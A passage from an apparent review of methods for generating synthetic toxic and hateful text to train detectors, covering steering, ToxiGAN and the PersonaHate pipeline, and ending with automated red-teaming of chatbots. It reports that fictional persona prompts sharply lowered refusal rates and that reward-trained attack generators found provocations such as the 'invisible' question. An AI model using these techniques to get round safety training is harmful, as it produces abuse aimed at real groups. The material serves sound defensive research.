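The model wrote nine paraphrases of each of 16,225 toxic comments, or 146,025 in all. Bodaghi and colleagues kept the 122,951 that scored at least 0.3. The usable yield, meaning the share of requests that return an example with the intended label after filtering, was therefore 84%. The toxicity reward raised the yield fairly little on these comments, from 75% to 84%, but from 40% to 95% on the mostly implicit hate speech in ToxiGen.

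These yields probably overstate how well the method works, because Perspective API supplied both the reward and the filter, and 0.3 is a low threshold. A team starting now would also need to replace Perspective API, which is about to close. When an open hate speech classifier supplied the reward, the yield on the larger dataset was 77%.

The F1 of a classifier based on BERT, a small language model that researchers often use for classification, rose from 82% with the original unbalanced data to 97% with the balanced data. But the test set seems to have been balanced too, which would explain most of the gain. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 10% of the first test set was toxic and about 50% of the second. In the first test, the classifier caught 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 3.3% of harmless ones. With the same error rates, its F1 on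 a balanced test set would be about 93%, so the change in test set accounts for about 11 of the 15 points. Some of the remaining four may come from paraphrases of the same comment appearing in both training and test data.

### Rewarding a model for toxicity

A model rewarded for toxicity tends to find whatever output scores highest and repeat it, even when it no longer makes sense as a reply. The drift penalty in *AugmenToxic* addresses this problem.

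*Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) inverts a known safety method by giving an AI judge written principles that describe harmful answers instead of harmless ones. The judge's ratings trained a reward model. The reward model became extremely confident about certain toxic themes, and the generator learned to return to those themes whatever the prompt.

Probability clamping caps the probability that the reward model can assign to one answer being better than another, so no single comparison can push the scores far apart. With clamping, the judge's average coherence rating rose from 2.82 to 3.24 out of 5, and a measure of diversity rose by about 43%.

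The evidence that this produces good training data is thin. Fang and colleagues did not systematically test whether the examples improve a safety system, and the judge that scored the final output had also ranked the training examples. The generator also learns to give practical help with illegal acts, so a team that only wants to detect insults would be creating a much more dangerous model than it needs.

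### Steering a model while it writes

Activation steering needs far fewer examples than fine-tuning. It adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state while the model writes, and leaves the model's parameters alone. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state h. If toxic and harmless texts tend to have different hidden states, the average difference gives a direction from harmless to toxic. With N pairs of a harmful text x⁺ and a harmless text x⁻, the vector for layer l is

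v⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h⁽ˡ⁾(xᵢ⁺) − h⁽ˡ⁾(xᵢ⁻)]

Before the model generates each token, the researcher replaces h with h + λv. The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the text away from the concept.

Deshpande and colleagues tested how useful this is for training classifiers. They chose four concepts:

- toxicity
- hallucination, or making up facts
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear
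- unfaithfulness, or contradicting or going beyond a document that the model should rely on

For each concept, they calculated vectors from 128 pairs and held back another 200 examples for tuning. They used two sizes of the open model OLMo-2, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and four ways of finding the vector: the mean difference above, the same vector scaled to length 1, and the directions found by two kinds of trained classifier. With ten strengths, that made 320 sets of answers. The smaller model gave the better balance of qualities in most comparisons, so they used it for the classifier experiments.

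Those experiments replaced all the real harmful examples in a training set with steered ones, then trained a Mistral-7B classifier to detect the concept in real text. The real examples were removed because keeping them made the methods hard to tell apart. With them still in the set, even badly steered data gave about the same AUROC as the original set. A team with plenty of real examples may therefore find that its choice of generator hardly matters.

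| Concept | Real examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

The best steered data beat prompted data on three of the four concepts, but most steering settings produced data that did not. Deshpande and colleagues trained 112 classifiers on data from a model steered at every layer, and 24 more, all for unfaithfulness, on data from a model steered at a single layer. Only 41 of the 136 did better than classifiers trained on prompted data: 31 for unfaithfulness, eight for sycophancy, two for hallucination and none for toxicity.

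"Three of four" also slightly overstates steering's advantage, because it compares the best of many steered runs with a single prompting run. A real team would have to choose its setting on validation data, before seeing the test result. If the setting is chosen that way from the published scores, steering no longer leads on hallucination (0.988 against 0.989), but it still leads on sycophancy and unfaithfulness.

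Only the toxicity row matters for the gardening forum, and based on that row, the forum would do better to use prompting than steering. Steering looks more promising for faults in an assistant's answers that are hard to produce convincingly by prompting. Even for those faults, steered examples were much worse than real ones.

### Why stronger steering reduces variety

Raising λ usually made the answers show the concept more clearly, but it made them less coherent and more similar to each other. Deshpande and colleagues measured similarity partly by compressing each set of answers, since repeated phrases compress well. Variety by this measure fell sharply as λ rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept. The vocabulary within a single answer often changed much less, so a researcher who reads a few steered answers one at a time could easily miss the loss of variety.

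They leave the cause to later work, but the formula suggests an explanation. The vector v is the same for every prompt, while h differs between prompts. Suppose two prompts have the hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 3), and v is (1, 1). Without steering, the cosine similarity between the two states is 0, meaning they point in unrelated directions. At λ = 3 they become (6, 3) and (3, 6), with a similarity of 0.8. At λ = 9 they become (12, 9) and (9, 12), with a similarity of 0.96. The difference between the states is still (3, −3), but it is now small compared with the part they share. Since the model rescales its final hidden state before choosing a word, the shared part increasingly determines the text as λ grows.

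A team therefore needs a setting that does reasonably well on success (how clearly the text shows the concept), coherence and diversity together. Deshpande and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean of the three, after rescaling each so that the worst setting tested gets 0 and the best gets 1:

H = 3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

Here are some invented scores for the forum's insult generator.

| Steering | Success | Coherence | Diversity | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
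|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

The ordinary average is highest for weak steering, which produces pleasant, varied posts that mostly aren't insults. The harmonic mean is highest for medium steering because a single low score lowers it sharply. In the strong setting, 1/D alone is 10, so near-perfect success cannot make up for posts that keep repeating the same insult.

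The harmonic mean is only a rough guide. It correlated positively with the classifier's AUROC for every concept, but when the researchers steered all layers the correlation never exceeded 0.49, so it explained at most about a quarter of the variation. For unfaithfulness, coherence alone was a better predictor. Success alone correlated negatively with AUROC for sycophancy (−0.41) and unfaithfulness (−0.57), so the settings that a judge rated most successful tended to produce worse training data. Steering also changed the length of the answers, so a classifier might learn to recognise length instead of the fault.

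### A small generator with neutral anchors

In Li and colleagues' ToxiGAN, the large model, a version of Llama 3.2, never writes anything toxic. The system is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator tries to write texts that a second network, the discriminator, will mistake for real ones. Each category of abuse has its own generator, a small recurrent network of an older type than today's language models, which first learns from real toxic texts in that category. Llama writes harmless texts in the style of the same platform, and these serve as anchors.

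In the toxicity step, the generator learns to move its text g away from the most similar anchor x, by minimising

max over x of cos(Φ(g), Φ(x))

where Φ turns a sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. In the authenticity step, it minimises 1 − Dᵢ(g), where Dᵢ(g) is the discriminator's estimate that g is a real text from toxic category i.

Both steps are necessary. A sentence about motorbikes and a string of random words are both far from "My tomatoes need more water", but neither is an insult. The authenticity step penalises both because they don't resemble the forum's real insults. If authenticity were the only goal, the generator could end up producing bland sentences that the discriminator rates as authentic. Li and colleagues alternate the steps because the two losses change at different rates during training, which makes it hard to find a fixed weighting for their sum.

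They tested the system on datasets from Twitter, Discord, Reddit and a mixture of Twitter and Gab. They kept half of the real training data and replaced the other half with generated text. The table shows F1 on hateful text, averaged over the four datasets, for classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa. The scores are low partly because the classifiers had to distinguish up to seven categories.

| What filled the gap | BERT | RoBERTa |
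|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Copies of real toxic texts | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| Translation into German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Mistral, prompted with five real examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| The missing real texts | 46.4 | 48.8 |

ToxiGAN had the best average score of any generated data and came close to real text. But its lead over the best alternative was only 1.1 points with BERT and 0.5 with RoBERTa, and these scores are averages of five runs with no measure of how much the runs varied. The ranking also changed between datasets. Back-translation beat ToxiGAN on the Twitter data with BERT, and Mistral beat it on the Twitter and Gab mixture with RoBERTa. Restoring all the missing real text gained only 2.4 points, so there was little room for any generator to improve the score.

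The anchors seem to help. When Li and colleagues removed both the Llama texts and the toxicity step, the average with BERT fell to 44.3, barely above the average with no added data.

The approach suits a team whose provider or employer won't allow a large model to write abusive text. The generator can write only the kinds of text it was trained on, so leaking it would do less damage than leaking a helpful-only model. For the same reason, it can't generate a new kind of abuse for which the team has no examples.

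### Matching the generator to the task

| Generator | Access needed | Refusals | Realism and variety | Main cost | Danger if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model, prompted | An account or open weights | From rare to nearly constant | Fluent, often too mild | Wasted requests and filtering | Low for models already on public offer |
| Helpful-only model | Usually only inside its developer | Few | Probably good, but untested here | Secure storage and access | High, on every subject |
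| Model fine-tuned on toxic text | Open weights and usually thousands of examples | Few | Close to real posts, may repeat them | Labelling and GPU time | Moderate, rising with the model's ability |
| Steered model | Open weights and a few hundred examples | Not measured separately | Both fall as steering gets stronger | Testing many settings | Moderate, since the vector is easy to copy |
| Small generator with neutral anchors | Labelled examples of each category | None | Close to real posts, limited to known categories | Adversarial training | Low |

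The danger column is a judgement, since none of these studies measured misuse. With that in mind, a team could choose as follows:

1. For safe answers to harmful requests, and for harmless posts that resemble harmful ones, use an ordinary safety-trained model. Its training is an advantage here.
2. For attack prompts, use the strongest instruction-following model that will do the work. An attack has to suit its target, and a paraphraser or a small recurrent network cannot plan one.
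3. For toxic text, send a few hundred trial requests to several models, including an open one tuned only to follow instructions. If the usable yield is adequate for every group and category, keep prompting.
4. If prompting fails and there are only a few hundred real examples, try steering for faults such as sycophancy or unfaithfulness. The evidence does not support it for toxicity.
5. If prompting fails and there are thousands of labelled examples, first see what copying and back-translation achieve. Then fine-tune an open model on several categories, or train a small generator with neutral anchors if no large model may write the abuse.
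6. For dangerous technical material, leave generation to a laboratory that already has a helpful-only model and can keep both the model and its output secure.

The gardening forum would probably stop at step 3, because its insults are mild and a freely available model such as Mistral is likely to write them when asked.

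## Producing and labelling hate speech examples, step by step

A large social network has a harder job than the gardening forum because it has to recognise hatred of dozens of groups, including some that rarely appear in its existing data. Zhang and colleagues built PersonaHate, a pipeline that generates examples of such hatred, labels them and trains detectors on them. The paper gives counts for nearly every stage, so a reader can work out where examples are lost and where labelling errors occur.

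### Groups and speakers

Zhang and colleagues started from the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on people for who they are, and a list of 34 identity groups. Seven are racial or ethnic, seven religious, six concern gender, five disability, five migration or origin, and four sexual orientation. The list comes from earlier work, including *HateBench*, for which Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six models write about the same groups from six short prompts, then labelled the output by hand. After they removed refusals, 7,838 texts remained, or about 230 per group, which is enough for a test but few for training.

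To get more varied text, PersonaHate gives the generator a persona, which is a short description of an imagined speaker's beliefs, background and manner. The researchers took long posts from 4chan's politics board that Perspective API had scored above 0.7 for attacks on identity, and had GPT-4o describe the likely author of each. This gave 305,616 personas, of which 257,473 remained after they removed near-duplicates. They added 200,000 general-purpose personas from a public collection called PersonaHub, for a total of about 457,000. They did not train on the 4chan posts themselves.

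The paper calls the 4chan personas hateful, but that label is only as reliable as the classifier's score. One published example comes from a post that complains about left-wing voters admiring celebrities and doesn't attack any of the 34 groups.

### Farthest point sampling

Running every persona against every group would have been far too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues selected 2,285. A random selection would mostly pick common types, such as the angry political commentator. They used farthest point sampling, which starts from a random persona and keeps adding the one least like any already chosen:

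pₜ₊₁ = argmax over i not in Sₜ of [ min over j in Sₜ of (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ) ]

Here Sₜ is the set chosen so far, and eᵢ is persona i's embedding, a vector of length 1 that represents the persona's meaning. The cosine distance, 1 − eᵢ · eⱼ, is 0 for identical directions and 1 for unrelated ones.

Suppose the pool has five personas, whose embeddings are two-dimensional vectors. Ana, Ben and Cal are impatient vegetable growers, Dee runs a flower shop, and Eli has never gardened.

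| Persona | Angle | Distance from Ana | Distance from nearest of Ana and Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0° | chosen first | – |
| Ben | 10° | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Cal | 20° | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Dee | 60° | 0.500 | 0.134 |
| Eli | 90° | 1.000 | chosen second |

Eli is farthest from Ana, so he comes second. Dee is then farthest from both and comes third. A random choice of three would include at least two of the vegetable growers 70% of the time.

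The usual measure of coverage is the fill distance, the largest distance from any member of the pool to its nearest chosen member. Choosing Ana, Eli and Dee gives a fill distance of 0.060, with Cal the farthest from a chosen member. Choosing the three vegetable growers leaves Eli out and gives 0.658. *On the Interplay of Subset Selection and Informed Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes each new pick as the centre of the largest empty ball in the dataset.

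With an ordinary distance, the method's fill distance is at most twice the best possible. *Whispering Wisely* (2026), which uses the same method to select speech recordings, does not claim this guarantee directly for cosine distance. In the example, Ana is 1.0 from Eli, but the distances from Ana to Dee and from Dee to Eli add up to only 0.634. With an ordinary distance, going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The fill distance under cosine distance is still at most four times the best possible. This is because, for vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so both distances lead to the same choices, and squaring turns the factor of two for straight-line distance into a factor of four for cosine distance.

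Zhang and colleagues ran the method separately on the two sources, selecting 1,285 personas from 4chan and 1,000 from PersonaHub. The selection took only 30 seconds and gave a fill distance of 0.686, a modest improvement compared with 0.781 for a random selection of the same size. The method tends to pick garbled or bizarre descriptions because they are far from everything else, so it would be worth reading the chosen personas before spending money on them.

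### What the personas change

The prompts present the task as fiction and ask the model to write a few sentences giving the character's opinion of one of the groups. Half ask for a negative opinion and half for a positive one.

Personas made the output more varied. With GPT-4o mini, the average cosine distance between texts rose from 0.42 for direct requests to 0.58 with personas. Personas that differed more from each other also tended to produce texts that differed more (a rank correlation of 0.61).

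The descriptions may not need much detail, however. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) had two large models answer 100 creative writing prompts as each of 100 PersonaHub characters. When they cut each description to its first clause, usually just an occupation, the answers were about as varied as before. PersonaHate has no such comparison, and detail may matter more for the 4chan personas, because the later clauses often describe the persona's attitude.

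The models also refused persona requests less often than direct requests for hateful content. The refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 29.5% for GPT-4o mini, from 100% to 79.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% for Claude 3 Haiku.

This comparison probably overstates how much the personas reduce refusals. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a separate test with 3,400 prompts per condition, but all three persona figures match the refusal rates in the main run to the decimal, and half the prompts in that run asked for positive content. GPT-4o mini answered so many prompts in the main run that it must have answered at least 41% of the negative ones. The other two models answered so few that nearly all their answers could have been to positive prompts. The persona prompts also differ from the direct ones in their fictional setting, which may account for as much of the drop in refusals as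 the personas do.

Personas can introduce stereotypes of both the speaker and the target. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned 90 personas to that year's ChatGPT and found that toxicity varied up to fivefold between them. Some groups received about three times as much toxicity as others, whichever persona was speaking. Kambhatla and colleagues cite other studies in which persona prompts flattened or caricatured the people they were meant to represent.

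In PersonaHate's own check, human annotators compared 400 personas with the 4chan posts behind them and flagged 3.2% as stereotypical. That is reassuring about the persona descriptions, but the check did not cover the texts that models wrote from them. Hate speech data should include some stereotypes, since a detector has to recognise them. But if the generators keep repeating the same few, or write every bigot in the same angry male voice, the detector may miss prejudice that is expressed more mildly. The positive prompts invite flattering generalisations about whole groups, so they risk teaching the detector that such generalisations are harmless.

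### From prompts to hateful texts

Each model received 2,285 × 34 × 2 = 155,380 prompts, and the eight models together received 1,243,040. They returned 791,283 valid texts, a compliance rate of 63.7%. The judges labelled 109,788 of these as hate, which is 13.9% of the valid texts and 8.8% of the prompts.

| Generator | Compliance rate | Hateful share of valid texts | Hateful texts per 100 prompts |
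|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 18.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 11.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 0.5 |

(The paper's text names two of these models as Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, so anyone repeating the work would need to check the code.)

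How often a model complied was a poor predictor of how many hateful texts it produced. Llama answered eight times as many prompts as Claude 3 Haiku but produced about 35 times as many hateful texts. Llama needed about five prompts per hateful text, and Claude needed about 189. The mismatch is even clearer between GPT-4o mini and Qwen. GPT-4o mini complied slightly more often, but Qwen produced nearly five times as many hateful texts. GPT-4o mini's answers were usually too mild to count as hateful.

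The 8.8% covers all prompts, and half of them were not meant to produce hate. Zhang and colleagues do not report labels separately for negative and positive prompts. If nearly all the hateful texts came from negative prompts, the yield on those was about 18% overall and 37% for Llama. So even Llama, which refuses almost nothing, produced hateful text for less than half of its negative prompts. The answers to positive prompts are also useful, as harmless texts about the same groups in the same voices.

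Refusal rates varied by group, as they did for Im and colleagues. Prompts about Jews produced valid texts 56% of the time, compared with 71% for prompts about men. But texts about Jews were also the most often hateful, at 27.0%, while texts about atheists were the least, at 3.5%. A team that counted only refusals would therefore have misjudged which groups would be short of hateful examples.

For the training set, the researchers took up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts per group. Only atheists (872) and heterosexual people (854) had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts, and the researchers matched these with the same number of harmless ones. The set has 33,726 texts of each kind, 67,452 in all, and uses less than a third of the available hateful texts. Leaving the rest unused hardly matters, since generation took about $120 in fees and 40 hours of GPU time.

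### Refusals that look like answers

PersonaHate first removes refusals by searching for stock phrases. This misses answers that contain abstract discussion of hate speech, comments on the model's own role, or the passage followed by a disclaimer. A second filter for these answers caught a further 8.6% of outputs, ranging from 0.1% for Gemini to 14.0% for Claude. The paper gives 791,283 as the number of texts both before and after this filter. The final labels add up to that number, so it must be the count after filtering, and the count before must have been higher.

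Reports differ on how accurately phrase matching detects refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) checked 504 responses by hand and found that a keyword filter never mistook a real answer for a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect refusals among other things. The hard cases were partial answers, such as a request for clarification or a stated limitation followed by some help, and people also disagreed about them.

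In persona writing, a filter that searches for "I cannot" would wrongly discard a gardening character's line, "I cannot stand people who overwater their tomatoes". First-person speech is full of such phrases, so the filter's perfect precision in another task may not carry over.

A refusal that isn't filtered out will probably be labelled *harmless*. The label is correct, but the example is unhelpful because real forum members don't write like a chatbot declining a request. If the harmless examples include enough refusals, a detector may learn to treat that tone as a sign of safety. It could then miss a hateful passage that includes a polite disclaimer.

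### Six judges and four votes

Zhang and colleagues used six models to classify each text as hate speech or not. Four are general language models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-2-9B), and two are moderation tools (OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 3). A text counts as hate speech if at least four of the six classify it that way.

They chose the threshold on *HateXplain*, a collection of Twitter and Gab posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. They left out the posts labelled offensive and tried four thresholds on the rest.

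| Votes needed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 67.8% | 95.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 of 6 | 74.2% | 91.8% | 82.1% |
| 5 of 6 | 81.8% | 79.1% | 80.4% |
| 6 of 6 | 85.2% | 30.7% | 45.1% |

Four votes gave the best F1, but the best single judges, Claude and Gemini, each scored 81.8% alone. Five more opinions added 0.3 points.

One reason is that language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

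n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, nine models from seven families had a φ of 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Six judges with the same correlation would be worth about 2.0. The task was not hate speech, but Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found a similar pattern there. All four of the models they tested were wrong on the same item 9.5 times as often as independent errors would predict.

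The calibration is weaker than it appears in the table. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) reported only moderate agreement between their crowd workers (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They list 13,749 hateful and normal posts, while Zhang and colleagues report calibrating on 14,385. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a detector's output differed from the dataset's labels, and considered 335 of those labels questionable. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about identity groups, so some of the judges' apparent false alarms may have been correct.

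The four-vote threshold was set on *HateXplain*, but the panel's error rates there also cannot hold for PersonaHate. The precision, recall and accuracy at four votes imply that the panel wrongly flagged about 24% of normal posts in *HateXplain*. At that rate, it would have labelled at least 24% of PersonaHate's texts as hate, but it labelled 13.9%.

Maximising F1 was also an odd goal because the team had three times as many hateful texts as it needed. It could have required five votes for *hate*, accepted only texts with zero or one vote as *harmless*, and discarded the texts in between. Instead, the harmless pool includes 87,602 texts with two or three votes for hate, about one in eight of its texts.

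### Judges that grade their own writing

All four general language models on the panel also served as generators. Bias towards their own writing seems unlikely to be a big problem here, since each judge saw only the text and not who wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models stopped favouring their own work when its source was hidden, and favoured whatever was labelled "yours". However, the items were lists of story constraints with no writing style to recognise, so the result may not extend to prose. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes part of the self-preference in earlier studies to judges' uncertainty about the right answer.

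Shared blind spots are more worrying. If a model does not classify a coded insult as hateful, it may include the insult in a "positive" passage and then, as a judge, label that passage non-hateful. PersonaHate's records keep all six votes, so a team could recount the labels without each model's vote on its own texts, using a threshold recalibrated for five judges, and see how many change.

Wang and Song found one such blind spot by inserting different groups into otherwise identical sentences. Two of their four models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Those models often described the statement about women as personal dislike of an individual. Adding a definition that named sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap, so PersonaHate's judges may have the same blind spot even though their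 instructions mention gender. Wang and Song tested different models from the ones on the panel, but a team can run the same test on its own judges in an afternoon, and should do so before trusting any comparison between groups.

### Checking the labels against people

Three people labelled each of 400 PersonaHate texts without seeing the judges' votes. The panel of judges agreed with the human majority on 87.0% of the texts. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, so the paper also gives Cohen's kappa, (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here Pₑ works out at about 0.52, and kappa is 0.727. The average kappa between pairs of human annotators was only 0.411.

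The comparison was easier for the panel because a majority of three is more consistent than any one of its members, so the result does not show that the panel is more reliable than a person.

The panel was much less accurate when the three people disagreed. They were unanimous on 281 texts, and the panel agreed with them on 276 (98.2%). To reach 87.0% overall, it must have matched the majority on about 72 of the other 119, or 61%, which is not much better than a coin toss. The researchers chose the sample to cover every level of agreement among the judges, so it contains far more hate and more borderline text than the full collection. The panel's accuracy on the full collection is probably above 87%, because three quarters of the texts there got no more than one vote for hate.

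### What the detectors gained

Zhang and colleagues tested their detectors on four benchmarks. *HateXplain*, Measuring Hate Speech and a Twitter set known as Davidson consist of social media posts that people wrote. The fourth is the model-written set from *HateBench*. The table shows average F1 before and after training on PersonaHate. The last two columns leave the model-written set out of the average.

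| Detector | All four, before | All four, after | Human-written, before | Human-written, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 78.4% | 68.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.9% | 78.7% | 37.3% | 76.3% |
| Detoxify-BERT | 71.1% | 75.4% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 75.2% | 77.3% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% | 76.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B improved by 7.7 points, and by just as much on human writing alone. It also beat Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta built on the same architecture, on three of the four benchmarks. The small detectors in the bottom three rows had already been trained on toxic or hateful text, and they gained much less. All of LFTW's improvement came from the model-written benchmark, and Cardiff's average on human writing fell. Annotators took 59% of PersonaHate's texts for human writing but rated its texts somewhat less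 natural than real posts (4.06 against 4.47 out of 5), which may partly explain why these two detectors didn't improve on human writing.

The Llama models had not previously been trained as yes-or-no hate speech classifiers, so any decent labelled data would probably have produced some of their gain. The experiments include no version trained on the same number of human-written examples. The closest comparison is between two small models. DeBERTa-v3, trained only on PersonaHate, averaged 77.5%, and Cardiff-RoBERTa, whose developers used 13 existing hate speech datasets, averaged 78.5% before it saw any PersonaHate text. Cardiff-RoBERTa may have had an advantage if those datasets overlap with the benchmarks. For a team with no labelled data, coming within a point of Cardiff-RoBERTa is a good result.

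The paper's introduction gives slightly different averages for some detectors (for example, 78.1% for LFTW and 77.8% for Llama-3.2-3B), but the differences are less than one percentage point. The discrepancies in the experiments on variety matter more. For DeBERTa-v3 trained on 10,000 examples from one generator and five groups, the text gives 69.1% and the table gives 72.4%. The significance tests are consistent with the table, so its figures are probably correct.

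By those figures, using eight generators instead of one raised F1 from 72.4% to 76.4% at the same training size, while covering 34 groups instead of five raised it to 74.7%. The paper reports a gain of 10.2 points from wider group coverage, but that compares 2,000 examples about one group with 10,000 examples about 34, so much of the gain may come from the extra data. The full set of 67,452 examples reached 77.6%, only 1.2 points above 10,000 examples from eight generators and five groups. A team on a budget would do better to add a second and third generator than to send more prompts to the first.

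The pipeline can also produce data quickly for a new subject. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 balanced examples about six recent topics, including masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. The model's F1 on a benchmark of such posts rose from 61.0% to 76.7%, higher than that of every commercial model they tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected only 3% of the posts labelled as mask-related hate. Most definitions of hate speech don't treat mask-wearers as a protected group, so Llama's improvement may come as much from learning the benchmark's broader definition as from learning to recognise a new kind of hatred.

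## Generating attack prompts for red teaming

A panel of judges can label a hateful post just by reading it. An attack prompt is different, because its value depends on how the target model answers. Red teams therefore generate attack prompts in a loop:

1. The generator writes a prompt, x.
2. The target model answers it with y.
3. A judge scores how harmful the answer is, and the team keeps the prompts that score highly.

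On the gardening forum, the generator would write requests to the forum's writing assistant, and the judge would check whether any reply was an insult. The judge's scores can also be used to train the generator.

### Four ways to find failures

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, built this loop at DeepMind. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was also the generator, and because nobody had trained it to refuse, refusals were not a problem. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher that they had trained to recognise offensive replies. They tried four ways of writing questions for the chatbot:

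1. In zero-shot generation, they gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. They collected 500,000 different questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply.
2. In few-shot generation, they put five of those questions into the prompt as examples. They chose the examples at random with weights of e^(r/0.1), where r is the judge's score. A question scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one scored 0.1. This drew more offensive replies, and the questions stayed about as varied.
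3. In supervised learning, they trained Gopher to imitate the roughly 18,000 zero-shot questions that had succeeded. The success rate was similar to that of few-shot generation, but the questions were less varied.
4. In reinforcement learning, they started from the supervised model and rewarded it for each question according to the judge's score of the reply. At the most aggressive setting, over 40% of questions drew an offensive reply.

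However, 78% of the questions at that setting contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the generator kept producing versions of that question. A developer could learn about that weakness from a handful of them, and the thousands of others would add little.

A milder setting produced questions about as varied and effective as those written by people whom earlier researchers had paid to provoke chatbots. The two sets of questions also exposed different faults. Of the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that most often signalled offence, 37 did not appear in the human collection. People asked openly offensive questions more often (36% of their questions, against at most 19% for any trained generator).

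The same loop can find other faults if the team changes the judge. Perez and colleagues replaced theirs with a rule that flagged replies containing 13 consecutive words from the training data, and found 1,709 of them. Another rule found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies, and some of the numbers belonged to real people.

### Why training for success repeats itself

Later papers write the goal of the reinforcement learning method as

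maximise E[R(y)] − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the generator, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from.

- E[R(y)] is the expected judge score, averaged over the prompts that the generator writes and the answers that the target gives.
- D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator has drifted. It is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the generator's own prompts. It is zero if the two models are identical, and large if the generator often writes things that the starting model would hardly ever write. As in *AugmenToxic*, the penalty discourages gibberish.
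- β sets how much the drift counts.

For any β above zero, the best generator gives each prompt a probability proportional to π_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β), where R(x) is the prompt's average judge score. Suppose the forum's generator can write only three attacks, A, B and C, with average scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and one harmless request, which scores 0. The starting model writes the harmless request 97% of the time and each attack 1% of the time. The table shows how often the best generator would write each request.

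| β | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 4% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 22% | 18% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the generator's attempts fail when the penalty is strong. With a weak penalty, the generator writes almost only attack A, even though B and C work nearly as well, because each attempt at B or C slightly lowers the expected score, which is an average over attempts.

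Results in actual training tend to be worse than those in this table, because the generator learns only from the prompts it writes. If it finds A first, A becomes more likely, leaving fewer chances to find B. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, point out that neither term of the objective rewards trying something new. Even a generator that still behaves randomly can keep reusing the same few attacks.

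### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues add two kinds of reward to the objective. An entropy bonus, −λ log π(x), is larger for prompts to which the generator assigns low probability, which keeps it from settling on one prompt. Novelty rewards compare each prompt with all those written earlier in training, with one penalising shared runs of words and the other similar meaning. Each time the generator repeats an attack, the novelty reward for that attack falls, so different attacks eventually earn a higher reward.

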